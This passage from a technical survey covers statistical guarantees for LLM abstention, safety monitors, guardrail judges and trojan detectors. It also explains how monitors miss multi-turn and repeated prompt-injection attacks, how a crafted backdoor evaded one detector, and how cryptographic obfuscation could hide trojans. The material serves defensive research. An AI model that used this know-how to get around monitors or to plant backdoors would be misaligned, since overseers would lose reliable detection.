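Here $n$ counts both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, so the p-value estimates the share of all outputs that are unacceptable and score no higher than $s$. This is the rate of unacceptable answers per prompt for a system that releases every output scoring $s$ or lower.

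The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which can limit the share of alarms that are false, here limits the share of released outputs that are wrong. It releases the largest set of outputs whose p-values are all at most $\alpha$ times the share of the batch released. In effect, it divides the estimated errors per prompt by the share of prompts answered.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts from the earlier example are the calibration set, and 800 of 1,000 new outputs score below the same threshold. Their largest p-value is at most 41/1,001, or 4.1%. With a target of 6%, the limit is 4.8%, so the system can release all 800. With a target of 5%, the limit is 4.0%, and the system may have to release slightly fewer.

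On TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, about 25% of answers were wrong. To meet a target of 5% wrong among released answers, the system withheld about half of the acceptable ones. If 5% of the released answers were wrong, it answered about 39% of the questions and missed only about 8% of the wrong answers. With OPT-13B, a weaker model that was wrong half the time, the system released almost no answers at the same target.

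Gui and colleagues also tried treating the model's stated probability of being right as if it were accurate. This exceeded the error limit and released fewer acceptable answers than their method. About 500 labelled examples were enough for good results.

The limit is only as meaningful as the definition of an acceptable output. In the X-ray experiment, a program extracted 14 findings from each report, and a report counted as acceptable if at least 12 matched the radiologist's, so up to two could be wrong.

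Gui and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the share of a batch's released answers that are wrong, averaged over all batches. Batches with no released answers count as 0%. Suppose a system releases nothing from 95% of batches and a single wrong answer from each of the others. Its false discovery rate is 5%, but the share of wrong answers among all the answers it releases is 100%. The two measures are close when batches are large and the system releases many outputs from each.

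*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) had already limited the error rate among the answers a model gives. It counts an answer as correct if it logically implies the reference answer. This allows for different wordings, but a correct answer with a false detail added also counts as correct, because it still implies the reference.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a high-probability guarantee for single questions rather than batches. The method chooses the threshold with Clopper-Pearson limits, as for misses, but counts errors only among the answers the system would give. If no threshold has a limit of at most $\alpha$, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

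Trying many thresholds is riskier for the error rate among answers given than it was for the miss rate. The miss rate can only rise as a detector becomes more permissive, but the error rate can rise or fall. If two of the ten least suspicious answers are wrong, giving only those ten produces an error rate of 20%. If three of the next 90 are wrong, giving all 100 lowers the rate to 5%. The operator therefore needs to correct for the number of thresholds tried.

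Dong and Shinnou's theorem requires a list of $K$ thresholds fixed in advance and allows each a failure probability of only $\delta/K$. With 100 thresholds, a 5% error limit at 95% confidence requires at least 149 calibration answers without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold. However, the algorithm printed in their paper tries every calibration score as a threshold and allows each the full $\delta$, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

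*I-CALM* (2026), which sets a threshold on the model's self-reported confidence, warns against choosing that threshold from uncorrected confidence intervals. One of its two valid methods tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stops when one fails. Each test can use the full $\delta$, because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only by wrongly accepting the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

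*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds a guarantee about how often the model answers, so a model that always abstains no longer counts as successful. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers the model gave were correct on average, the best result among the methods compared.

### How much must a system withhold?

Some targets require a lot of abstention however good the detector is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Suppose the loss on each prompt is between 0 and 1 and averages $\mu$ when the model answers everything. The system answers a share $p$ of prompts, and the average loss on those answers must be at most $\alpha$. Answered prompts then contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the overall average. Withheld prompts contribute at most $1-p$, since no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

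$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$$

and solving for the share withheld gives

$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In one of Kotte's tasks, models had to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24. With a target of 0.10, any system that uses this model's answers must withhold at least 15.6% of them (0.14/0.90). For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.42, the minimum was 35.6%. A better model can lower these minimums, but more calibration data cannot.

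The minimum applies to errors among the answers given, and similar reasoning gives minimums for the other two error rates. To reduce wrong answers per prompt from $\mu$ to $\alpha$, a system must withhold at least $\mu-\alpha$ of its answers. To keep the miss rate below $\alpha$, it must withhold at least $(1-\alpha)\mu$ of them. The table compares the three minimums for a base rate of 10%.

| What the 5% limit applies to | Methods | Highest possible miss rate | Minimum withheld |
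|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers per prompt | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | 50% | 5.0% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | Dong and Shinnou; Kotte | 47% | 5.3% |
| Misses | *FactTest* | 5% | 9.5% |

The miss rate in the first two rows would be high even if the score ranked every wrong answer as more suspicious than every correct one. Withholding the most suspicious 5.3% of answers would meet the limit on errors among the rest, but the system would still release nearly half of the model's errors. It would not withhold more, because these methods choose the threshold that lets the system answer as many prompts as possible.

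Kotte then checked how often real systems could get a guarantee at all. The experiment covered 716 configurations, each a combination of a model, a dataset, a score and a target of at most 20%. A configuration passed if some threshold left at least 20 calibration answers and their true average loss was below the target with 90% confidence. The number that passed depended on the statistical test:

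| Test | Configurations certified |
|---|---:|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting test | 80 (11.2%) |

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when the losses vary little, because it takes their variance into account. In the betting test, an imaginary gambler bets that each loss will be below the target. If the true average loss is above the target, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever increases tenfold is at most 10%. A tenfold gain therefore certifies the threshold. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data.

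The 80 certified configurations were mostly easy cases. In 72 of them, losses varied little, and the only dataset with such low variation on average was one where models extracted data into a fixed format, with an average loss of 3%. The betting test certified eight of the 628 configurations whose losses varied more. Raising the target to 40% let the best test certify 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions, but few users would accept answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

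Kotte attributes the low numbers on hard tasks mainly to the minimum abstention. This minimum explains only part of the difficulty because it assumes a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, models were wrong on 44% of questions, so a target error rate of 10% among answered questions requires abstaining on at least 38%. The best score had an AUROC of 0.82. If its values for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, the system must abstain on about 78% of questions to meet the target. It would let through about 5% of the wrong answers and withhold 64% of the correct ones.

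## Can harmful behaviour be caught at a guaranteed rate?

An operator with labelled examples of attacks can guarantee how often a detector will catch similar ones. Most abstention methods limit errors per prompt, but several methods for harmful behaviour calibrate only on attacks, so their limits are much closer to a true miss rate. False alarms are again the difficulty. One recent detector refused 5% of harmless conversations and still let 47% of human-written attacks succeed.

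### Single requests

Operators commonly screen requests by asking a general-purpose language model whether to block or allow each one. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, point out that many such judges return only a verdict. Anthropic's API does not provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's does not provide them for its reasoning models. The operator then has no score on which to set a threshold.

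The operator can still change the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it what to block. GPT-5.4 mini missed 38% of the attacks in one dataset with a short, simple prompt, but as few as 1% with better prompts.

The simpler of the two methods that Jawad and colleagues propose, called CPS, works as follows:

1. An automatic prompt optimizer writes 20 candidate prompts, using labelled training examples.
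2. The judge applies each prompt to a separate set of known attacks, and the operator counts the misses.
3. The operator computes an upper limit on each prompt's true miss rate and rejects every prompt whose limit exceeds the target.
4. Among the remaining prompts, the operator picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the miss rate at which a prompt would have only a small probability $\beta$ of missing as few attacks as it did in the test. The Deepset dataset, for example, had 149 known attacks for this test. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the operator accepts a 10% chance of certifying a prompt whose true miss rate is higher than that. If there were only one prompt, $\beta$ could be 10%, and the prompt could miss at most nine of the 149 attacks. A prompt with a true miss rate of 10% would miss nine or fewer only 6.3%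 of the time.

If all 20 prompts had a true miss rate just above 10% and their errors were independent, at least one would pass this test 73% of the time. Jawad and colleagues therefore divide the allowed 10% chance of a wrong pass among the prompts, as Dong and Shinnou do with thresholds, so that $\beta$ is 0.5% for each. A prompt can then miss at most five of the 149 attacks, or 3.4%. An operator who limits misses with a threshold on one score can skip this correction because thresholds have a natural order, but it is still needed for prompts, which have none.

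Correcting for the choice among several prompts doesn't require many more examples. If a prompt misses none of the known attacks it is tested on, certifying a miss rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 attacks when it was the only prompt tried, 104 when it was chosen from 20, and 149 when it was chosen from 200.

A more serious problem is that all 20 prompts may be inadequate. Jawad and colleagues tested CPS on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and target.

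Their other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to the test results. In each round, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to let more harmless requests through, and one uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. The prompts could gradually adapt to the particular attacks in the test set, so CRISP restricts how much information about that set reaches the search. It compares a limit computed from the training attacks with the limit from the test attacks. If the training limit is more cautious, the search receives only that limit. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

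CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, on attacks not used in the search or the certification. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in documents and other outside text, while Deepset contains attacks typed by the user. In the other two datasets, the judge screens replies for leaks of a confidential system prompt or of private data.

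| Dataset | Known attacks for certification | Target miss rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIPIA | 903 | 10% | 1% | 22% |
| BIPIA | 903 | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| BIPIA | 903 | 30% | 18% | 11% |
| Deepset | 149 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Deepset | 149 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Deepset | 149 | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| System-prompt leaks | 140 | 30% | 8% | 40% |
| Private data | 889 | 30% | 22% | 4% |

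The miss rate stayed below its target every time, but some targets are too lenient for a safety system. Few operators would be satisfied, for example, with a guarantee to catch 70% of leaks of private data.

The results also show a disadvantage of choosing among prompts. On BIPIA with a 10% target, the judge missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 22% of harmless texts. An operator with a threshold could have raised it to reduce false alarms, letting the miss rate move closer to the limit. A search over prompts can only choose among the ones it finds. When Jawad and colleagues repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random data splits, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average miss rate was 9% for a target of 20% and 15% for a target of 30%. No certified prompt exceeded its target on the test data.

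Both methods use labelled attacks both to write the prompts and to certify them, so the resulting judge is no longer an unsupervised detector. An operator could instead write a prompt by hand and use labelled attacks only to certify it. But the simple prompts that the searches started from missed 17% to 60% of attacks, depending on the dataset and the judge.

### Whole conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a detector for such attacks. After each user message, the model drafts a reply, and the detector scores how suspicious the conversation is so far, including the draft. If the score reaches the threshold, the conversation ends and the user never sees that reply.

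To set the threshold, the operator needs $n$ malicious conversations, with a label for the first harmful reply in each. An alarm after that reply comes too late. The number that matters for conversation $i$ is therefore the highest score up to and including the first harmful reply:

$$m_i = \max_{t \le h_i} s_i(t)$$

where $s_i(t)$ is the score at turn $t$ and $h_i$ is the turn with the first harmful reply. If a conversation scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 and the third reply is the first harmful one, $m_i$ is 0.6. If the model never gives a harmful reply, $m_i$ is infinite, because the attack fails without any help from the detector.

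The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these numbers, with $k$ equal to $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, as for single cases. A new attack succeeds only if its own number is below the threshold, so

$$P(\text{user sees a harmful reply} \mid \text{malicious conversation}) \le \alpha$$

on average over calibration sets. This holds if the conversations are exchangeable, even though the messages within each conversation depend on one another.

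The guarantee limits successful attacks, which is the same as limiting misses only if every attack would succeed without the detector. If the model itself refuses half of the attacks, a 20% limit on successful attacks allows the detector to miss 40% of the other half. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the model under attack, one that behaved normally and one instructed to comply with the last request in a malicious conversation. Results for the compliant version, marked HC for "high compliance", better reflect the detector's own performance.

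#### An outlier score built from harmless conversations

The detector can use any score. One option is an existing classifier's estimate of the probability that the latest message or reply is harmful. Zhang and colleagues add an unsupervised score, which needs only a collection of harmless conversations. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, and the score is the average distance from the new reply $y$ to the five most similar replies in the collection:

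$$s(y) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{y' \in N_5(y)} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(y') \rVert$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding and $N_5(y)$ is the set of five nearest harmless replies. A reply unlike anything in the harmless collection gets a high score.

The operator can combine this score with a classifier's score by adding the two and calibrating the sum, or by giving each its own threshold. If the system stops a conversation as soon as either score reaches its threshold, an attack succeeds only when both stay below, so calibrating each for a 10% limit is enough. If the system waits until both scores have reached their thresholds, an attack succeeds when either stays below, so each needs a 5% limit to keep the total below 10%.

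The outlier score works much better on some attacks than on others. In one set of tests, attacks had to be caught before the model replied, so the score compared the user's message with harmless messages. At a false-refusal rate of 5%, the outlier score alone could guarantee stopping 79% of attacks in the GPT-HC dataset and 60% in Gemini-HC, but only 25% in SA-WC-HC.

The same language models wrote both the attacks and the harmless conversations in the first two of these datasets. In SA-WC-HC, the attacks came from human red-teamers and the harmless conversations from real chatbot users. Real users ask about a wide range of things, so a malicious message is less likely to stand out. This is a problem for detectors that rely on harmless data alone, because SA-WC-HC is closer to what an operator would face.

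#### Attack success at 5% false refusals

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose the best combination of classifier and scores for each dataset. They then measured how many attacks succeeded when the system refused 5% of harmless conversations. The table compares the result with the best of six existing classifiers, picked with hindsight.

| Dataset | Attacks written by | Model under attack | Attack success, best classifier | Attack success, Conf-Guard |
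|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| SA-WC-HC | People | Compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-HC | Gemini | Compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-HC | GPT | Compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| SA-WC | People | Normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini | Gemini | Normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT | GPT | Normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |

On Gemini-HC, the difference between 13.0% and 12.5% is one conversation out of 208. The improvement is larger on the human attacks, but those test sets are small. SA-WC-HC has only 89 attacks, so the margin of error around 47.2% is about ten percentage points either way.

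These figures are measurements, not guarantees, because the experiment fixed the false-refusal rate and measured attack success. A user of the guarantee would instead fix the limit on successful attacks and let the false-refusal rate vary, and Zhang and colleagues recommend setting that limit in advance. At 5% false refusals, the strictest limit that any combination could guarantee was 14.5% on Gemini-HC and 45% on SA-WC-HC. A 5% limit on successful attacks would therefore require refusing more than 5% of harmless conversations on either dataset. Accepting more false refusals does help with human attacks, and attack success on SA-WC-HC fell to 23.6% when the system refused 12.4% of harmless conversations.

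#### Who labelled the conversations?

The guarantee also depends on labels that came mostly from the models involved. The attacking model labelled its own messages as harmless or malicious, and the model under attack labelled its own replies. Three people checked 10% of the malicious conversations in the three high-compliance datasets. On average they agreed with 95.5% of the labels, and all three gave the same answer for 90.4% of turns.

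This agreement is high, but the reviewers checked existing labels instead of labelling the conversations from scratch, which makes agreement easier. The overall figure also doesn't measure how many harmful replies the model overlooked. If a model fails to label its own harmful reply, that reply counts as safe in calibration. This can only increase the conversation's number $m_i$, which raises the threshold and lets more attacks through.

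#### What can 15 conversations support?

Zhang and colleagues also calibrated with as few as 15 malicious conversations, and the guarantee still held in their tests. As they emphasize, it holds for a calibration set of any size, but 15 conversations cannot support a strict limit on the share of malicious conversations missed. The lowest limit that doesn't require stopping every conversation is 6.25% (1/16), or 18% if it must hold with 95% confidence.

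Results also vary a lot between small calibration sets. With 15 conversations and a target of 20%, $k$ is 3. If every attack would succeed without the detector, about one calibration set in eight gives a threshold that lets through more than 30% of attacks. With 60 conversations, which a company could obtain from a red-teaming exercise, the results were already close to those with 416.

### Monitoring while the model writes

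A detector can also check a reply or a chain of reasoning while the model is still generating it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple version in which a second model, called a verifier, scores the text after every step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. A step can be a single token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply in a conversation.

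The monitor flags a text if its highest score is above the threshold, so the operator can calibrate on one number per text. The operator uses safe texts to limit false alarms or unsafe texts to limit misses. A single threshold normally cannot meet strict limits on both unless the verifier is very good. Schirmer and colleagues describe an average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee for each type of error.

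Their definition of a miss is more lenient than Conf-Guard's. A text counts as caught if the alarm comes at any point, even after the user has read the harmful part. A monitor could therefore meet a 5% limit on misses by raising every alarm at the last step, so they also report the delay, which is how much of the text the model had written when the alarm came.

#### Controlling misses or false alarms

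Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on misses only with mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker model, Mistral 7B, solved them step by step, and a verifier trained to recognize errors in mathematical reasoning scored each step. The miss rate stayed at its target for both models. The false-alarm rate was high when the target was strict, and higher for Claude than for Mistral.

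They connect this difference with Claude's higher accuracy (90%, compared with 26% for Mistral). But the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged, so having more correct answers doesn't raise it. A more likely explanation is that Claude's errors are harder to spot. If they look much like correct reasoning, a threshold low enough to catch them will also flag many correct solutions.

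The experiments on harmful text controlled only false alarms and then measured how much harm the monitor caught. The results depended on the verifier. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the verifier was a small model that its developers had trained on the same dataset to recognize harm token by token, and it caught nearly all harmful replies. On conversations from a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and it always caught fewer than 80%. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the guarantee would not have noticed the difference.

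#### A trained verifier and the model's own probabilities

Running a verifier at every step takes a lot of computation, so Schirmer and colleagues tried a score that adds almost none, based on the probabilities the writing model assigns to its tokens. They scored each step by its least probable token, on the theory that an unusually uncertain choice may signal an error. The score requires no labelled errors, so the detector is unsupervised.

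The token probabilities were a much weaker detector than the verifier. On Mistral's solutions, with false alarms limited to about 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of wrong answers and the token probabilities caught about 50%. Random alarms at that rate would have caught 30%.

This comparison concerns wrong answers, and the gap could be larger for harmful text. A model that can't do a calculation reliably may well assign a low probability to the next number. There is less reason to expect low probabilities when a model complies with a harmful request, because the harmful continuation can be easy to predict.

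#### E-valuator

A single threshold ignores how the score changes over time. The method that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, developed for AI agents uses the whole history of scores. After each action, it compares how likely that history would be in a failed run and in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{failed run})}{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{successful run})}$$

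If the scores so far are three times as likely in failed runs as in successful ones, $M_t$ is 3. In successful runs, this ratio averages 1 however long the run lasts. As in the betting test, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole run.

That argument requires the true probabilities, but the method can only estimate them from labelled runs. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the version with the fixed threshold exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral. Sadhuka and colleagues offer a safer version, which sets the threshold using the highest ratio from each run in a separate set of successful runs. This version never raises an alarm if that set has fewer than 59 runs, the usual minimum for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

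Using the history can catch more failures. Sadhuka and colleagues set a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. Their method caught 78% of failed runs, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Calibrating a threshold on the verifier's score alone caught 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage. The safer version of e-valuator caught the most harmful conversations in the red-teaming data, but simple thresholds caught more on FineHarm and raised alarms earlier. But their measure of delay includes only the texts a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only obvious cases can appear faster than one that also catches difficult ones.

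E-valuator bounds false alarms but not misses. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could bound misses by swapping the roles of failed and successful runs. The swapped test would clear a run once there was enough evidence that it was going well, and would clear a failed run at most 5% of the time. But it would flag a run only if the run ended without being cleared, which is too late to prevent harm. The user could instead keep the original ratio and set its threshold on failed runs, since the rank argument works for any score. The experiments covered mathematics and question answering, so neither approach has been shown to work for harmful actions.

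#### A guarantee about the guardrail's opinion

A method can bound the risk of generated text without any labelled harm if it defines risk by a classifier's score instead of by actual harm. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a safety classifier checks each claim as the model writes it. If the classifier rates a claim as too risky, the system deletes it and the model tries again. The paper defines the risk of a finished reply as one minus the classifier's probability that the reply is safe, and uses calibration prompts to derive an upper limit on this quantity.

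If the classifier is 99% sure that instructions for making a poison are safe, those instructions add only 0.01 to the measured risk. Rewriting can make the problem worse, because the harmful claims most likely to survive are the ones the classifier fails to recognize. As with a judge's labels, limiting actual harm would require labelled examples to measure how much the classifier misses.

### Steps, runs and repeated attempts

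A guarantee covers one unit, which may be a single step, a complete run or everything one attacker tries. A limit for one of these can say little about the others. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate $p$ at each step and the steps are independent, its false-alarm rate over $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If steps are independent, a 5% rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Gao points out that the steps of a real run are usually not independent. Without that assumption, the rate over ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and more data about single steps would not narrow that range.

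The remedy is to calibrate on the highest score in each run, as Conf-Guard and the monitors for unfinished text do. Each run then counts as only one calibration case, however many steps it has. One of Gao's experiments used agents that operate business software through a web browser. The test data included 2,237 monitored actions, but the calibration set had only 23 independent kinds of task with safe runs. A 10% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence requires 29, so the monitor could not raise any alarms.

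*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supervises an agent operating a phone and measures risk per action. A trained model scores each tap or text entry the agent proposes, and the system carries out those with low scores. Conformal risk control enforces a limit, such as 1%, on the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out.

If every run has 20 actions, a 1% limit allows an average of 0.2 harmful actions per run, so up to one run in five could include one. As with a limit on wrong answers per prompt, the total includes blocked actions, and the limit doesn't restrict misses when harmful actions make up less than 1% of that total.

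A longer run can make a miss less likely, because the monitor only has to flag one of the harmful steps. If its errors were independent, a monitor that misses half of all harmful steps would miss only 3% of runs with five such steps. Repeated attempts by an attacker make a miss more likely, because only one has to get through. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks from BIPIA and produced many variants of each, using changes such as scrambled letters and harmless padding. A detection prompt from an optimizer that ignores the miss rate missed 37% of single attacks. With 40 variants of each attack, it let through at least one version of 80% of them.

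The prompt that CRISP had certified for a 10% miss rate did much better, letting through a variant of at most two of the 30 attacks after 100 tries. This is an observed result that the certificate doesn't guarantee, because it doesn't cover repeated attempts. However, in the main test the CRISP prompt for this judge and target blocked 42% of harmless texts.

The choice of unit also helps explain why one of Gao's detectors caught none of the 38 unsafe AgentDojo cases at its 5% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. A threshold has to be much higher to avoid flagging any of ten safe attempts at a task than to avoid flagging a single safe attempt. The same detector caught four of the 38 cases at its 10% setting.

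Another detector, which read the model's activations at the last token of its input, caught 20 of the 38 at the 10% setting. But it raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts, or 19%, almost twice the limit. Gao calculates that so many false alarms would have only a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The calibration set was large enough for the guarantee, but the test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks.

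## Can a guarantee cover trojans with unknown triggers?

No detector can guarantee a low miss rate against every possible trojan unless it also flags most harmless cases. Several detectors caught nearly all the triggered inputs in their developers' tests, but those tests covered only particular trojans. A bound for a new trojan requires known trojans that resemble it, and each of these counts as only one calibration case.

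### Trojaned models and triggered inputs

An operator who downloads a model can check whether it contains a trojan, and will deploy a trojaned model if the check misses it. While the model is in use, the operator can also check each input for a trigger. A miss here lets one triggered input through.

Checking inputs to one model and checking whole models require different calibration data. A thousand clean prompts are plenty for limiting false alarms on inputs. To limit how often clean models are falsely flagged, the operator needs a collection of clean models, and a new clean model must be exchangeable with them.

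The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, looks for traces of a trojan in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In a later test, a threshold based on one training recipe flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms. For one family of models, the threshold depended on a single clean model. A new clean model has a 50% chance of scoring higher than a single earlier one, so a threshold at that score can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 50%.

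### An impossibility theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a detector could work without any knowledge of the attacker. In their set-up, a model trains on $N$ examples. Either all of them come from a clean distribution $P_0$, or an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ with draws from another distribution $P_b$. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to decide which of the two happened. If both are equally likely, its probability of error is

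$$R = \frac{\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate}}{2}$$

and guessing gives 1/2.

In the theorem, the attacker can choose any $P_b$ that overlaps with $P_0$ by at most a small amount $\beta$. This means that their total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event) is at least $1-\beta$. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector has a worst-case error of 1/2, even if it is given all the training data and the exact $P_0$.

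The proof is a version of the birthday problem:

1. Clean data is uniform over $K$ possible examples.
2. The attacker picks a secret list of $M$ examples at random, with $M$ at most $\beta K$, and draws all the poisoned examples from this list.
3. If $M$ is much larger than $N^2$, the training data almost certainly contains no repeated draws from the list. Without repeats, it looks exactly like clean data, because the list itself is a random sample of clean examples.
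4. Averaged over all possible lists, the detector therefore does no better than guessing. There must be at least one list for which it does no better than this average.

In numbers, the worst-case error is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} \exp\left(\frac{-N^2}{M-N}\right)$$

With 1,000 training examples and a list of 100 million, the minimum is 49.5%. If the number of possible examples is infinite, the list can be as long as the attacker likes, and the minimum rises to 1/2. The proof needs some overlap between $P_b$ and $P_0$, although the theorem's wording also allows $\beta = 0$. Without overlap, a detector that knew $P_0$ could look for examples that clean data never contains.

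Real data has a finite number of possible examples, but usually far too many for this to help. Pichler and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most 10% with $\beta = 0.001$ would take at least $10^5$ training examples for a small table of heart-disease patients and $10^{942}$ for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The same formula gives more than $10^{233}$ for texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

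Detection is possible when the data can contain only a very few distinct examples, because the detector can compare how often each one appears with how often it should appear. With ten distinct examples and 10% of the data poisoned, the paper's second theorem guarantees an error below 10% once there are about 26,500 training examples.

#### Triggered inputs

Pichler and colleagues prove a similar result for triggered inputs. The worst-case error is at least $r$, the smaller of the probability that a case is a clean input to a clean model and the probability that it is a triggered input to a trojaned model.

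If triggered inputs make up 1% of cases, $r$ is at most 1%, but a detector that never raises an alarm also has an error rate of only 1%. The proof gives a more informative result for the worst case, where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 100%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore miss 95% of triggered inputs, as many as if it raised alarms at random on 5% of all inputs.

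The false alarms in this result are on clean models. If the operator knows that the model has a trojan, $r$ is 0 and the result gives no bound. The secret-list construction still works in that case, because a triggered input that is not in the training data looks like a clean input.

### Why detectors can still catch particular trojans

The worst case in the proof is artificial because its clean data, including the labels, is uniform and so contains no patterns for a model to learn. Real text has many patterns, and an attack on a real model has to work with them.

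The definition of a trojan is also very broad, because it requires someone to have altered the training data but does not require the model to misbehave. In the proof, a new triggered input has almost certainly never appeared in training, and the secret list has no pattern, so the model could not recognize the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a working trojan in a language model can escape every detector.

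Pichler and colleagues construct a working trojan that evades one detector. The detector projects each training point onto a fixed direction and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows this direction can flip the labels of some points and move them so that the projected data still pass the test. With half of 150 training points poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it did not detect the attack, although the classifier's decisions had changed.

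*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers only attackers whose method works for a randomly chosen trigger. The altered model must behave as before on almost all other inputs, and the detector must recognize the trigger when it arrives. Detection is often possible under these rules, depending mainly on the VC dimension of the model class, which measures how many different patterns its functions can fit. If a model class can be learned efficiently, triggers can also be detected efficiently.

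A detector can also succeed by assuming something about the attack. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has trained the model to produce one fixed output. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain that output, three passes of training expose the model to it 3,000 times, but to each ordinary example only three times. The model then reproduces the attacker's text with unusually high confidence. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It caught close to 100% of triggered outputs in most tests. A trojan that produced varied outputs would probably leave a weaker trace of this kind.

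### Trojans hidden by cryptography

Cryptography can make a working trojan undetectable, at least in theory. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy could then sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

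A simple version of the trojan would check whether the least significant digits of an application contain a password. The bank could find this check by reading the model's code, and anyone who found it would learn the password. Work from 2022 had already shown how to use digital signatures to hide a trojan from a buyer who can only query the model. The buyer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and trojaned models differ.

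Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to buyers who have all the weights. Their result depends on three assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way to rewrite programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.
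- Honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets.

An honest developer converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest developer can use this process to plant a trojan that no efficient test can detect. Even a buyer who sees some triggered inputs cannot work out how to make new ones. The version for language models also assumes there is a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text.

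The construction is purely theoretical, and the theorem does not cover a model released with its ordinary weights. The theorem also concerns checks on the model, and an operator who receives a triggered input has more information. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* reaches a similar conclusion about inputs. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient method can reliably recognize triggers for all polynomial-size circuits, which include practical neural networks. A guarantee that relies only on clean data and feasible computation therefore cannot cover every trojan.

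### Detectors that read the model's internals

Activation-based detectors don't require knowledge of the trigger, but their results vary greatly. Johnston and colleagues tested them on quirky models, in which certain names in the prompt trigger a faulty rule. The clean data contained easy questions with four names that call for correct answers. The test used hard questions and other names, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing the names in the clean data.

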